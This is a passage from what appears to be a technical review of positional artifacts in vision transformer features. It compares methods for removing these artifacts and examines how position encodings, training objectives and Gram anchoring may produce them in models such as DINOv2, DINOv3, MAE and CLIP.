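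Cuttano and colleagues also kept only the leading principal components, with and without the projection, and measured how often a point on one object matched the right place on another. With 32 components, the projection raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. The gain shrank to 2.8 points as they kept more components. The projection thus removes variance that takes up leading components but contributes little to matching. This test does not show how much of that variance is positional.

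The calibration images were black, white, noise, and horizontal and vertical gradients. Because five or ten of them gave almost the same score as one noise image, the researchers conclude that the positional subspace is stable. Strictly, the scores show that the accuracy is stable. Two different sets of 500 directions could produce the same accuracy, so a more direct check would compare the sets themselves:

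*overlap = ‖B₁ᵀB₂‖² / 500*,

where the double bars with the square denote the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.49 for unrelated ones, since each covers almost half of the 1,024 directions. Repeating the calculation for only the first 5 or 20 directions would show whether the leading ones recur more reliably than the rest.

### Removing only directions that predict position

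Venkataramanan and colleagues remove far fewer directions from Franca. Their method, RASA ("removal of absolute spatial attributes"), is the repeated removal described earlier, in which each round projects out the two directions that a linear predictor of the coordinates uses. Eight rounds remove at most 16 of the 768 directions in the base model. All the rounds can be combined into one matrix and multiplied into the weights of the last layer, so the corrected model runs as fast as the original.

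They tested the base model on VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, and on ADE20K, which has 150 classes:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, nearest neighbours | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| ADE20K, nearest neighbours | 35.0 | 35.3 |
| VOC, trained linear layer | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| ADE20K, trained linear layer | 46.0 | 46.0 |

This is the expected pattern if the removed directions mainly encode position. The nearest-neighbour method improves, while the linear layer, which could already give those directions little or no weight, performs no worse without them.

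But the gains are small. After two rounds, the nearest-neighbour scores were 76.2 and 34.5, no better than with the original features. The researchers chose eight rounds because the scores peaked there, so some of the gain may come from that choice. The unchanged linear scores are not conclusive either, since removing almost any 16 of the 768 directions might do little harm.

Venkataramanan and colleagues measured the dependence on position more directly, without using segmentation. They grouped patches from COCO photographs into 65,000 k-means clusters and computed how widely each cluster's patches were spread over the image. Many of DINOv2's clusters were concentrated at fixed positions. RASA increased the spread, so fewer clusters depended on location.

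### Averaging over flipped and warped views

Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper averaged features over transformed views of micrographs, which does not require an estimate of the pattern. Their method reverses each view's transformation in its feature map before averaging, so the content lines up while the fixed pattern falls in a different place each time.

Averaging over flips cancels only patterns that change sign under reflection. With coordinates from −1 to 1, averaging a left-to-right ramp with its mirror image gives (*x* − *x*)/2 = 0. The radial pattern *x*² + *y*² is the same after a flip, so averaging leaves it unchanged. This explains the leftover centre-symmetric patterns that Pawlowsky and colleagues noted.

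Cuttano and colleagues added homographies, which distort an image as if the camera had viewed the scene from another angle. These move patches towards or away from the centre, so they can weaken radial patterns too. If each spot in the image landed at a completely random location in every view, averaging 12 views would leave a twelfth of the positional variance. Mild warps leave more because they move patches less.

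Averaging 12 views recovered two thirds of the projection's gain on COCO but required running the network 12 times per image. The comparison is not entirely fair to averaging, because the researchers describe using averaged features for both matching and segmentation. They apply the projection only for matching, so location can still help group patches within an image.

Averaging features across views can also improve them for reasons unrelated to position. For instance, patch borders cut an object differently in each view, and averaging smooths out the resulting errors. To isolate the effect of the fixed positional pattern, researchers need to compare two methods that use the same views, only one of which models the pattern.

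### Separating the photograph from the grid

Yang and colleagues made this comparison as part of their work on denoising. Their method fits the three terms described earlier to 768 random crops of one photograph:

1. Resize every crop to the network's input size and store its patch features. For DINOv2, each crop gives a grid of 37 by 37.
2. Set up a neural field *F*, a small network that takes a point's coordinates in the original photograph and returns a feature vector.
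3. Set up a second field *G*, a table with one adjustable vector for each of the 1,369 grid locations. All crops share this table.
4. Adjust *F* and *G* until their sum is close to the stored features in both direction and length.
5. Freeze *G* and continue training *F* together with a third network, which predicts what the sum still misses. A penalty keeps this third term small.

*F* then provides the cleaned feature map.

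The crops make the separation possible because the same object appears at several grid locations. Suppose one channel has these values:

| | Left side of the crop | Right side of the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's ear | 5 | 3 |
| Wall | 2 | 0 |

Both objects score 2 higher on the left, and the ear scores 3 higher than the wall on either side. *F* can therefore be 3 for the ear and 0 for the wall, with *G* equal to 2 on the left and 0 on the right. Adding 1 to both values of *F* and subtracting 1 from both values of *G* would fit the scores equally well. The crops determine only the differences within each field, so they do not fix a common zero point for different photographs.

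For the comparison, Yang and colleagues labelled pixels in the 2012 version of VOC by finding the nearest class averages from training images:

| Features | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 65.35 |
| *F* fitted alone | 67.81 |
| *F* fitted with *G* | 70.82 |
| *F* fitted with *G* and the third term | 70.94 |

Fitting *F* alone is a form of view averaging and raises the score by 2.46 points. Including *G* adds another 3.01 points. Combining many views cannot explain this second gain, so it is some of the best evidence from removal. The third term, which allows position and content to interact, adds only 0.12 points. This is consistent with most of the harmful pattern being simply added to the content, although the method limits the third term by penalising it and introducing it late.

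### The learned denoiser

Fitting the fields takes 100 to 160 seconds per image, and separately cleaned feature maps may not be comparable with one another. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a denoiser on 10,000 pairs of original and cleaned maps. The denoiser is a single transformer block with its own position vectors. It is about 8% of the size of the original model and cleans a new image's feature map in one pass.

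They then trained linear layers on the original and denoised features of base-size models. Depth accuracy here means the percentage of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Model | VOC2012 mIoU, before and after | Depth accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 63.00, 66.22 | 73.19, 73.53 |
| DeiT-III | 70.62, 73.36 | 72.16, 71.36 |
| EVA02 | 71.52, 73.15 | 63.68, 68.52 |
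| CLIP | 77.78, 79.01 | 73.95, 74.61 |
| DINOv2 | 83.60, 84.84 | 86.88, 87.58 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 83.64, 84.50 | 87.88, 88.26 |

Segmentation improved in all six models and depth accuracy in five. However, the denoiser can do more than remove a fixed pattern, because its block is nonlinear and attention lets patches exchange information. It also learns to reproduce maps built from hundreds of enlarged crops, and these maps can contain details that a single pass misses. Even when the denoiser was trained on maps from *F* alone, its features outperformed the original ones, though they did worse than those from the full version.

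Extra parameters alone do not guarantee a gain. Two small convolutional denoisers scored 82.15 and 83.27 on VOC2012, below the 83.60 of the original DINOv2 features. Yang and colleagues also argue that parameters cannot be the main reason for the gain, because their denoised base model beats DINOv2-giant, a model 13 times as large, for which DINOv2's developers reported 83.0. That comparison is unconvincing, since the unmodified base model already beats 83.0 in Yang and colleagues' setup. A better control would train the same transformer block on the same images with targets that still contain the fixed pattern. The denoiser trained on *F* alone comes closest to this control, although combining the views had already weakened the pattern in its targets.

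DINO's result is another reason not to attribute the whole gain to position. Its VOC score rose by 3.22 points, more than any other model's, even though the researchers had seen very few artifacts in its feature maps. DINO also had the lowest starting score and so the most room to improve.

The largest gains were in object discovery, where a program draws a box around an object without training on labelled boxes. The score is the percentage of images in which the box overlaps a labelled one well enough. DINOv2's score on VOC2007 rose from 30.8 to 58.0. Yang and colleagues used the norm of the patch features to locate the object, so high-norm outliers in the background would directly cause misplaced boxes. Removing those outliers could account for much of the gain.

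The DINOv2 version with registers, which are meant to remove such outliers, still improved from 38.0 to 56.1, so outliers probably do not explain all of the improvement. But the denoiser also had the unintended effect of making feature vectors longer on objects than on the background, which could improve object discovery whether or not the positional pattern became weaker.

### Position that remains after denoising

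Pawlowsky and colleagues tested the denoiser with their positional probe on the small DINOv2 model. The score fell from 0.86 to 0.80 on micrographs, from 0.71 to 0.68 on textures and from 0.89 to 0.83 on noise. On micrographs, the typical error in a predicted coordinate therefore grew only from about 11% to 13% of the image's width. The denoiser may have reduced the variance due to position by more than these scores reflect, but it did not remove all positional information.

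The denoiser weakened left-right patterns but made up-down patterns more prominent. When the denoised features were used to segment battery micrographs, the results showed the same up-down bias. This may be because the denoiser was trained on upright photographs, in which the top and bottom usually show different things. Training a denoiser on photographs in random orientations would test this.

Pawlowsky and colleagues did not test the noise projection, and Cuttano and colleagues acknowledge that their matching tests do not show complete removal. Refitting a probe after the projection would show how much position can still be read linearly from the other 524 directions.

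### Tasks that benefit from location

Removing position can also discard useful information. Cuttano and colleagues give the example of sky, which is easier to recognise when the features indicate that a patch is near the top of the image.

Yang and colleagues encountered this problem in object detection, the task of drawing boxes around objects and naming them. Detectors trained directly on the denoised features were no better than those trained on the originals. The researchers suspected that denoising had removed information needed to place the boxes, so they added fixed sines and cosines of the patch coordinates to the denoised features. DINOv2's detection score then rose from 81.4 to 81.9.

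Adding the same position vectors to the original features gave 81.5 for DINOv2 and slightly lowered the average over six models, from 79.2 to 79.0. So the vectors seem to help mainly after denoising, which fits the researchers' explanation. The probe results make that explanation less certain, because denoised features still allow a rough estimate of location. But that estimate may not be precise enough to place a box, and the probe used the small model, while the detectors used base models.

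*DINO-KNN* applies the same projection with the same 500 directions to DINOv3-Large, then labels each patch by a vote among the 15 most similar patches in annotated reference images. With one reference image, the projection raised average mIoU from 40.3 to 44.3 on four sets of natural images and from 30.1 to 31.3 on four medical ones. With five, it raised the natural-image average from 53.2 to 56.7 and the medical average from 43.0 to 43.7.

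With five references, the gain vanished on the three ultrasound datasets. The paper's explanation is that anatomical structures appear in similar places in every scan, so location helps to identify them, whereas an object in a photograph can be anywhere. The gain would have less reason to depend on layout if the projection helped only by removing an average feature or other dominant directions. But ultrasound images differ from photographs in many other ways. Shifting the reference and target scans by different random amounts would test the explanation more directly. If it is right, the projection should start to help once location no longer identifies the anatomy.

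## Tracing the patterns to position encodings and training

The position encoding is a likely source of the fixed component, because a plain vision transformer has no other information about location apart from the image itself. Some of the evidence is only correlational. Yang and colleagues found that the patterns in DINOv2's features look like its response to a blank image, and that models with sinusoidal, learned and rotary encodings all have artifacts. All these models had some kind of encoding, so testing whether it causes the pattern requires removing or replacing it.

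### Training without position vectors

Yang and colleagues compared the standard DINOv2 with a version trained without position vectors. They saw clear artifacts in the standard version's feature maps and none in the other version's. They published pictures but no measurements, so they could have missed a faint pattern.

The architecture almost guarantees this result. Without a position encoding, shuffling the input patches only shuffles the output features, so location can affect a feature only through what photographs tend to show there. The comparison still helps to identify the artifacts. High-norm outliers change location from image to image and could have survived the removal of the position vectors, but the visible artifacts disappeared.

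*Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that convolutional networks and some language models can work out positions without an explicit encoding. However, both have a built-in asymmetry. Convolutional networks often surround the image with zeros, which mark its edges. In the language models, each word can draw only on itself and earlier words, so later words have more to draw on. A plain vision transformer has neither asymmetry, because it has no such padding and every patch can draw on every other.

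*Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) investigates whether a standard vision transformer without a position encoding can learn spatial structure by predicting patch coordinates during training. Such a network can learn that sky is usually at the top, but the shuffling argument implies that it cannot locate a patch in a uniform micrograph.

### Replacing the encoding in DINOv2

Instead of training from scratch, Pawlowsky and colleagues changed the encoding of an existing model, the small DINOv2:

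1. They set the position vectors to zero and kept them there.
2. They added ALiBi's distance penalty to every attention layer, with the same slope in every head. They divided all distances by the largest one.
3. They trained the changed model to reproduce the original model's features for COCO photographs, with 15 passes through the data at 224 pixels and 5 at 518.

The original features contained the positional pattern, so the training rewarded the model for reproducing it. The researchers blanked the four most positional channels because weak long-range patterns otherwise tended to return, but a probe can still locate patches almost as well as before from the remaining 380 channels.

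The ALiBi model still did not learn the pattern. On micrographs, the positional probe's R² fell from 0.86 to −0.06. The same procedure lowered R² from 0.97 to −0.31 in a small DINOv3 model.

The researchers repeated the procedure for DINOv2 with fixed sinusoidal vectors instead of ALiBi, to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the network too much for it to relearn the pattern with any encoding. They blanked the same channels and kept the same training settings, and the gradients returned in the PCA pictures. Neither the fine-tuning nor the blanking can therefore explain why the ALiBi model lost them. Because only the encoding changed, this is the best evidence that the encoding is responsible for the pattern in DINOv2.

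A third version had no position encoding. The table shows the mIoU of linear layers trained on each version's features. For the middle column, the researchers shifted each test image circularly, then shifted the features back before applying the layer.

| Version of small DINOv2 | VOC2012 | VOC2012, shifted | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 76.0 | 24.0 |
| No encoding | 75.7 | 75.7 | 23.5 |
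| ALiBi | 76.9 | 76.9 | 23.9 |

The scores are close, so the ALiBi model seems to have kept most of the object information in the original features. But these benchmarks are a weak test of whether losing location does harm. The shift lowered the original model's score by only 0.2 points, so its linear layer cannot have relied much on absolute location.

The encoding makes a larger difference when there are few labels. The researchers trained a classifier on five electron microscope images of nickel superalloys, using a few scribbled labels, and tested it on 17 others. They combined the transformer features with older image filters. With the fewest labels, mIoU was 57 for ALiBi features and 29 for the original features. With more labels, the best scores were 75 and 69.

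Without an encoding, the model could not tell a cat's white shoulder from the equally white background in one photograph, a kind of failure that benchmark averages do not show. The ALiBi model did better in such cases because it can use the distances between patches. But on images much larger than those used in training, its features also became less coherent and followed local colour and texture more closely.

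### How a relative encoding can reveal absolute position

RoPE, like ALiBi, uses only the relative positions of patches, yet before its encoding was replaced, the DINOv3 model had an even higher probe score than DINOv2. To see which encodings can produce a ramp, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer with 32 channels and four heads to output the coordinates of each location in a fixed 32 by 32 grid of random values.

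The layer succeeded with learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors, and both one-dimensional and two-dimensional RoPE. It failed with ALiBi and without an encoding. The failure without an encoding is a useful control, because memorisation of which random value belonged to which location could otherwise explain the successes.

Because the input was fixed, however, the RoPE layer could also have used particular random patches as landmarks and computed every location from its offset to them. A new image would not contain these landmarks. Drawing new random values at every training step would be a stricter test.

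RoPE can also reveal absolute position through the edges of the image, without landmarks. Suppose an attention head makes each patch in a row of five identical patches attend equally to the class token, itself and all patches to its left. RoPE allows this because an attention score that depends on the offset can be high on one side and low on the other. Patch 1 has no patches to its left, so half of its attention goes to the class token. Patch 5 attends to all five patches as well as the class token, so the class token gets a sixth of its attention.

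| Attention to the class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each patch draws on itself and all patches to its left | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Each patch draws on itself and its immediate neighbours | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The same, with the row joined into a ring | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If a channel is 1 in the class token's value and 0 in the patches' values, the first head turns it into a curve that falls from left to right. Every score between patches depends only on their offset, but the edges determine how many patches lie at each offset. The class token is necessary in this example because averaging identical patch values would give the same result everywhere. Registers or patches with different content could serve the same purpose.

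The class token could reveal position even more directly. If the network rotates the patches' queries but leaves the class token's key unrotated, the token behaves like a patch at coordinate zero. In DINOv3, that is the centre of the image, so a patch's offset from the token is its absolute position.

The coordinate jitter that Siméoni and colleagues used to train DINOv3 does not prevent any of this. It stretches or shrinks the coordinates, which can move the left edge to −2 or −0.5 but never to the right of the centre.

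An encoding based on distance can also reveal the edges (second row of the table), but it cannot tell the left edge from the right because it treats both directions alike. Pawlowsky and colleagues avoided this edge effect by measuring distances as if opposite edges of the image touched (third row).

ALiBi's success also depended on other settings. Long-range gradients returned when each head learned its own slope, and leaving the distances unnormalised increased the bias too. The researchers suggest that heads with different slopes can reconstruct position over several layers. But if distances wrap around in both directions, every patch has the same set of distances, whatever the slopes. The gradients would then have to come from rounding errors or from the image itself, perhaps from the seam where its opposite edges meet.

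### How position changes with depth

If DINOv2 gets its position information once and DINOv3 gets it in every layer, the position information in their features should change differently with depth. Pawlowsky and colleagues checked this by fitting a left-to-right probe to each channel at each layer, averaging over 15 images. In DINOv2, many channels were positional at the start, but their scores fell in later layers. In DINOv3, the scores rose with depth. Both models had a few channels that were much more positional than the rest.

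Two other observations fit this explanation. The original DINO also adds learned vectors at the input, and its patch features became less positional in deeper layers, as DINOv2's did. In *AutoRASOR*, the averaged similarity maps of micrographs showed a stronger positional pattern in DINOv3's later layers.

A single channel's score can fall even if the network still encodes position. Suppose a ramp and the other variation in a channel each have a variance of 1, so the ramp accounts for half of the channel's variance. If later layers add content until the other variation reaches 9, the unchanged ramp accounts for only a tenth. In DINOv2, the probe's score on all channels together stayed about the same from layer to layer, but classifiers that had to identify the exact patch became less accurate. The network therefore seems to lose some precision while keeping a rough location.

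To see how models use position, Mannes and colleagues swapped positional features between patches in models with added position vectors, which lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. In models with RoPE, they found that attention builds up position information and rebuilds it when it is withheld. One head does most of the rebuilding, and removing the rotations from that head lowered accuracy more than removing them from any other head.

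These interventions support the idea that RoPE can renew position information in successive layers. They do not show that the information has to remain in the final patch features, since a network can use location in its middle layers and discard it later. EVA02 may do this, since it applies RoPE as DINOv3 does but its final features score close to zero on the probe.

### Gram anchoring as a possible cause

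DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in both its training and its position encoding. Cuttano and colleagues suspect that Gram anchoring, a training objective that preserves similarities between patches, strengthened DINOv3's positional pattern, and they name the different position encoding as another possible contributor. Removing directions estimated from noise hardly changed DINOv2's matching accuracy but raised the base DINOv3 model's accuracy by 3.1 to 6.6 percentage points.

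Siméoni and colleagues introduced Gram anchoring to solve a problem with long training runs. As they trained their largest model, classification kept improving, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. More and more unrelated patches had similar features. The researchers therefore took an earlier version of the model, whose patch similarities were better, and trained the current model to match them:

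*L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²*

Each row of *X_S* is one patch feature from the current model, scaled to length one, and *X_G* contains the earlier model's features for the same image. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the cosine similarity between every pair of patches. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. Rotating all the features of an image together doesn't change the loss, so the features can move as long as their similarities stay the same.

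The researchers began using this loss after a million steps and updated the earlier model every 10,000 steps. In a refinement, they gave the earlier model images at twice the resolution and reduced its feature maps to the normal size, which made the maps smoother. The full method raised mIoU on ADE20K from 50.3 to 55.7.

The loss could preserve a positional pattern. If each feature is a positional component *m* plus everything else, the similarity of patches *p* and *q* includes the product *m_p · m_q*. When the earlier model has a positional component, this product is part of the target for every image. The loss might even strengthen the pattern, because neighbouring patches often have similar content, and the current model could reproduce some of that similarity by adding a component that changes smoothly across the image. This is only a possible mechanism, and the improvement in segmentation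 does not test it.

How Meta trained the smaller DINOv3 models also complicates the hypothesis. Siméoni and colleagues trained the small, base and large models to reproduce the outputs of the 6.7-billion-parameter model. They did not use Gram anchoring for this or for adapting the smaller models to high resolution. Cuttano and colleagues tested the small, base and large models, and Pawlowsky and colleagues tested a slightly enlarged version of the small one. Gram anchoring can therefore have affected their results only through the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

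That indirect route is plausible. The sinusoidal version of DINOv2 copied a positional pattern from its teacher, and *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* describes student networks that did the same. But the hypothesis requires that the teacher has a strong pattern, that Gram anchoring strengthened it, and that the students copied it. Measuring the largest model's positional component just before and just after Gram anchoring began would test whether Gram anchoring strengthened the pattern. If the component is equally large in both versions, Gram anchoring is unlikely to be the cause.

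*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) gives another reason to test the loss directly. It compares standard Gram anchoring with a version whose reference model starts from DINO. In a base model, the DINO reference substantially improved matching between views. In a large model, it did not consistently improve matching, but deep layers retained more information about patch appearance. The effects of Gram anchoring thus depend on the reference and on model size, so a finding about how it affects position at one size might not hold at another.

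Gram anchoring cannot explain positional patterns in general, because DINOv2 and MAE were trained without it and still have them. At most, it could help explain why the patterns are stronger in DINOv3.

### Why an encoding may not be enough

Chen and colleagues argue that position vectors are unlikely to be the whole cause of the artifacts. They added up to 16 registers to a copy of OpenAI's CLIP and trained it to reproduce cleaner feature maps, made by averaging over shifted and flipped views. In some runs they trained only the registers, and in others they also trained the position vectors. Training the position vectors always helped, but it helped less with more registers.

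This experiment measures how well two remedies work together, but it does not show what caused the problem. Suppose either remedy can correct the same 60% of the errors. Once the registers have corrected them, changing the position vectors adds nothing, even if those vectors caused all the errors. Retraining the vectors may also fail to remove a pattern that depends on both the vectors and the later layers.

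The disagreement is partly about what counts as an artifact. Chen and colleagues include any patch whose feature does not fit the local content of the image, whether or not the artifact is fixed in place. They also tested this question on CLIP, for which they reject the assumption of fixed artifacts. Their conclusion may well be right for artifacts that are not fixed, but it is weaker evidence about the fixed component of DINOv2, for which the ALiBi and sinusoidal versions provide a more direct test.

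Supervised models are better evidence that an encoding alone is not enough to keep position prominent at the output. DeiT and CLIP add a learned position vector to each patch at the input, just as DINO does, but a probe detects little positional information in their final features. The later layers, which depend on training, must therefore determine whether position remains prominent.

Yang and colleagues identify position vectors as the main source of the artifacts, but they too write that the underlying reason remains unclear. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspect that self-supervised training in general preserves position, but they have not explained why. SAM, a segmentation model that started from MAE and then learned from labelled masks, complicates this hypothesis. Its features are still strongly positional, which could be left over from MAE or result from learning to make a separate prediction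 for each part of the image.

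## How the patterns differ between training objectives and model sizes

Two comparisons of the same families of models give almost opposite results. Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted positional probes and got high scores for DINO and MAE but low ones for CLIP and DeiT. Yang and colleagues looked at feature maps of photographs and saw few artifacts in DINO and MAE but clear ones in CLIP and DeiT-III. Of the models both groups examined, only DINOv2 has a strong pattern in both comparisons.

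### The scores side by side

The table combines the probe's R² with the maximal information coefficient (MIC) and Yang and colleagues' visual judgment. The three MIC values are for the original features, the location term and the meaning term. All the models are base-size except DINOv3, which is a slightly enlarged small model, and SAM, whose features have 256 channels. A dash means nobody reported a result.

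| Model | Probe, micrographs | Probe, noise | MIC: original, location, meaning | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.97 | 0.98 | – | – |
| MAE | 0.79 | 0.70 | – | Few |
| SAM | 0.77 | 0.91 | – | – |
| DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.44, 0.54, 0.22 | Clear |
| DINO | 0.71 | 0.52 | – | Few |
| DeiT | 0.21 | 0.01 | – | – |
| DeiT-III | – | – | 0.34, 0.32, 0.06 | Clear |
| CLIP | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.11, 0.14, 0.08 | Clear |
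| EVA02 | 0.09 | −0.10 | – | Clear |
| Plain vision transformer, trained on labels | 0.07 | −0.05 | – | – |

The probe scores fall into two widely separated groups. On micrographs, the highest score in the lower group is DeiT's 0.21, and the lowest in the upper group is DINO's 0.71. The groups contain the same models on noise and on photographs of textures, where the lower group scores at most 0.10 and the upper group at least 0.57.

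The order within the upper group is less reliable. MAE ranks slightly above DINOv2 on micrographs but well below it on noise. DINO and DINOv2 have nearly equal scores on micrographs but very different scores on noise. Only DINOv3 holds the same rank on all three kinds of image, always first. The number of channels also affects the scores, because a probe fitted to a few dozen patches detects a ramp more easily among SAM's 256 channels than among MAE's 768.

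In the lower group, the scores on noise are about what a probe would get from features with no positional information. With 768 independent channels and 50 fitted patches, the formula for unpredictable targets gives an R² of about −0.07. Even DeiT's R² of 0.21 on micrographs is weak, since it corresponds to a typical error of 26% of the image's width, compared with 29% for always guessing the middle.

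Supervised features can still contain positional information when their probe score is low. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, a classifier predicted exact patch locations almost perfectly from the early layers of both the label-trained model and DINOv2. DINOv2 then kept more information about exact position in layers 5 to 8, but accuracy ended at about 20% for both models, roughly 40 to 50 times the accuracy of random guessing.

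The amount of data can explain much of the difference between these results and the probe's. The classifier learned from more than a million patches, while Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted each probe to a few dozen patches of one image, so the classifier could find a far weaker signal. The layout of the photographs may also have helped it. The supervised models therefore seem to retain some positional information, but not as the strong, simple ramps that a probe can find in a single micrograph.

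### Where the rankings conflict

The conflict is mostly between the visual judgments and the probe. The two numerical measures, MIC and the probe score, are both high for DINOv2 and low for CLIP. CLIP's original features have an MIC of 0.11, barely more than the 0.08 for the meaning term, from which Yang and colleagues had tried to remove all effects of location. The patterns they saw in CLIP's feature maps therefore have little connection with a patch's row or column taken separately.

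The numerical measures conflict only for the DeiT family. DeiT-III's MIC of 0.34 is closer to DINOv2's than to CLIP's, while DeiT's probe scores are low. But DeiT and DeiT-III are different models, which could explain the discrepancy. Nobody has published MIC values for DINO or MAE, the two most disputed models, so MIC can't be compared with the probe on them.

The MIC values are easier to compare with one another than with chance. The meaning terms of DeiT-III and CLIP have MIC values of only 0.06 and 0.08, below the usual chance level for a single feature map. Yang and colleagues may have pooled patches from several images, which would lower the chance level, or used a different algorithm. We therefore can't tell from the MIC of 0.11 alone whether CLIP's original features are more related to position than expected by chance.

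### Testing the grid-and-ramp explanation

A plausible explanation is that the two groups detected different patterns. A grid is easy to see in the feature map of a photograph, but a smooth ramp can be mistaken for a change in lighting, sharpness or scenery. A linear probe for coordinates detects ramps but misses grids. If this explanation is right, DINO and MAE should have smooth positional patterns, CLIP and DeiT-III should have fine ones, and DINOv2 should have both.

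The evidence for positional patterns in DINO and MAE is good. Using their own method, Yang and colleagues found mostly smooth location patterns in both models. Pawlowsky and colleagues found individual MAE channels that are clear ramps on micrographs, much like those in DINOv2. The two groups agree about the form of the pattern in MAE, even though one of them saw few artifacts in its feature maps. The results for DINOv2 are consistent with this, since researchers have found both gradients and grids in its features.

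Lin and colleagues' *κ* responds to both ramps and grids, so it provides another check on the probe's ranking. Both *κ* and the probe scores on noise are lowest for DINO, followed by MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3. *κ* describes attention keys instead of patch features, but the agreement suggests that the probe's ranking of the self-supervised models does not depend on the probe responding more strongly to ramps than to grids.

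The best clue to the patterns in CLIP and DeiT-III is the MIC of their location terms. A location term is the same for every crop of a photograph, so it should contain no image content. If one of its channels were a clean left-to-right ramp, that channel's MIC with the horizontal coordinate would be about 1. CLIP's location term has an MIC of only 0.14, but a chessboard-like pattern could have a value that low and still depend entirely on location. The values for DeiT-III (0.32) and DINOv2 (0.54) would fit a mixture of fine patterns with some ramps or stripes.

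CLIP's low score has other possible explanations. If CLIP had no fixed pattern, the location term would contain leftover errors from the fit, which would also score low. Pooling patches from different photographs could also lower the scores, because the method does not give the location terms of different photographs a common zero point.

A linear probe for patch coordinates can miss a fixed pattern, such as one along the image border. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* describes "holes" along the border of the feature maps of SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, learns from captioned images. Suppose a channel is 1 at the border and 0 everywhere else. Its average is the same on the left and right halves of the image, and on the top and bottom halves, so a linear probe using this channel alone could do no better than guess the center of the image for every patch.

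High-norm outliers could instead explain some of what Yang and colleagues saw. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) compared attention maps from DINO, DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, and found isolated extreme values in all except DINO's. Yang and colleagues made the same division by eye, although outliers, unlike grids, change position with the image.

Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in DINOv2-base, so outliers cannot explain the artifacts in that model. They did find outliers in the base-size versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, where they could account for part of the visible noise. However, Yang and colleagues also drew zero-input maps for several models besides DINOv2, and these maps resembled the artifacts in a photograph. A blank image has no background regions that differ from the rest, so the resemblance is evidence for a fixed pattern.

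The grid-and-ramp explanation is well supported for DINO, MAE and DINOv2, and plausible but less certain for DeiT-III and CLIP. Chen and colleagues argue that CLIP's artifacts do not stay in place, which is a further reason to doubt the explanation for CLIP. Measuring *κ* on the patch features of CLIP and DeiT-III would test it directly. A high value with a low probe score would indicate a fixed pattern that the probe misses, while a low value would mean that most of the variation on noise images does not stay in place.

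### Different models under the same name

Part of the conflict may have a duller cause, which is that the two groups did not always test the same models. Pawlowsky and colleagues list theirs by family and size, without exact version names. Yang and colleagues do give version names, and these reveal several differences in training and input size:

| Name in the comparison | Version used by Yang and colleagues | Patch grid in training | Patch grid in the tests |
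|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Standard release | 37 × 37 | 37 × 37 |
| DINO | Standard release | 14 × 14 | 32 × 32 |
| MAE | Standard release | 14 × 14 | 32 × 32 |
| DeiT-III | Trained on ImageNet labels | 14 × 14 | 32 × 32 |
| CLIP | Trained on captions, then on class labels | 24 × 24 | 32 × 32 |
| EVA02 | Version with caption training | 14 × 14 | 32 × 32 |

The name "CLIP" is misleading for Yang and colleagues' model, which was trained on two billion captioned images from the LAION collection and then on the class labels of two versions of ImageNet. Pawlowsky and colleagues cite the original CLIP paper from OpenAI, whose model learned from captions alone. Any difference between the two groups' CLIP results could come from the data or from the additional training on labels. The artifacts in Yang and colleagues' pictures also don't show the effect of caption training alone.

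DeiT and DeiT-III both learn from labels, but they use different training recipes. The 0.21 and 0.34 in the first table come from different models, measures and images. A probe score for DeiT-III or a MIC value for DeiT would at least remove the difference in model.

In the main results of Yang and colleagues' object detection test, the unmodified features score 80.9 for CLIP and 75.8 for DeiT-III, but the appendix swaps the two numbers. We therefore can't tell from these results which model benefits more from denoising.

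A subtler difference is that DINOv2 ran on the grid size of its final training phase, while the other models ran on larger grids than they were trained on. Yang and colleagues filled the larger grids by interpolating between the position vectors. When a grid grows from 14 to 32 patches per side, the original locations end up about 2.3 patches apart, with interpolated vectors between them.

Interpolating position vectors can add a fine grid pattern that is the same for every image, because vectors between the original locations can be shorter than those at them. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.71. The effect should be smaller in a real model, because neighbouring position vectors are usually more alike than this and Yang and colleagues' bicubic interpolation also reduces the loss of length.

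Interpolation cannot be the main reason for the conflict, because DINO and MAE went through the same interpolation and looked clean, while DINOv2 had clear artifacts without any. Interpolation could still strengthen the grids in DeiT-III, CLIP and EVA02. Running these models at their original input sizes would show how much of the grid remains without it.

Enlargement also affects ramps and grids differently. A ramp remains a ramp when stretched, but a grid pattern that repeats every two patches in an image 14 patches wide repeats every four or five when stretched to 32 patches. Pawlowsky and colleagues' micrographs are even larger, at 37 to 50 patches per side with 16-pixel patches. Their probe should therefore still detect a ramp that a model learned on small images, while a grid may look quite different from one paper to the next.

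Pawlowsky and colleagues list MAE's position vectors as learned, while Yang and colleagues call them fixed and sinusoidal. MAE's original code supports the second description, because it fills the vectors with sines and cosines and does not update them during training. This affects how we interpret MAE's score, because a sine whose wavelength is much longer than the image is almost a straight ramp. MAE therefore receives ramp-like signals at the input and does not have to learn them. DINO has learned vectors and its patterns are also smooth, so smooth patterns do not require sinusoidal vectors.

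### Labels, captions and patch-level training

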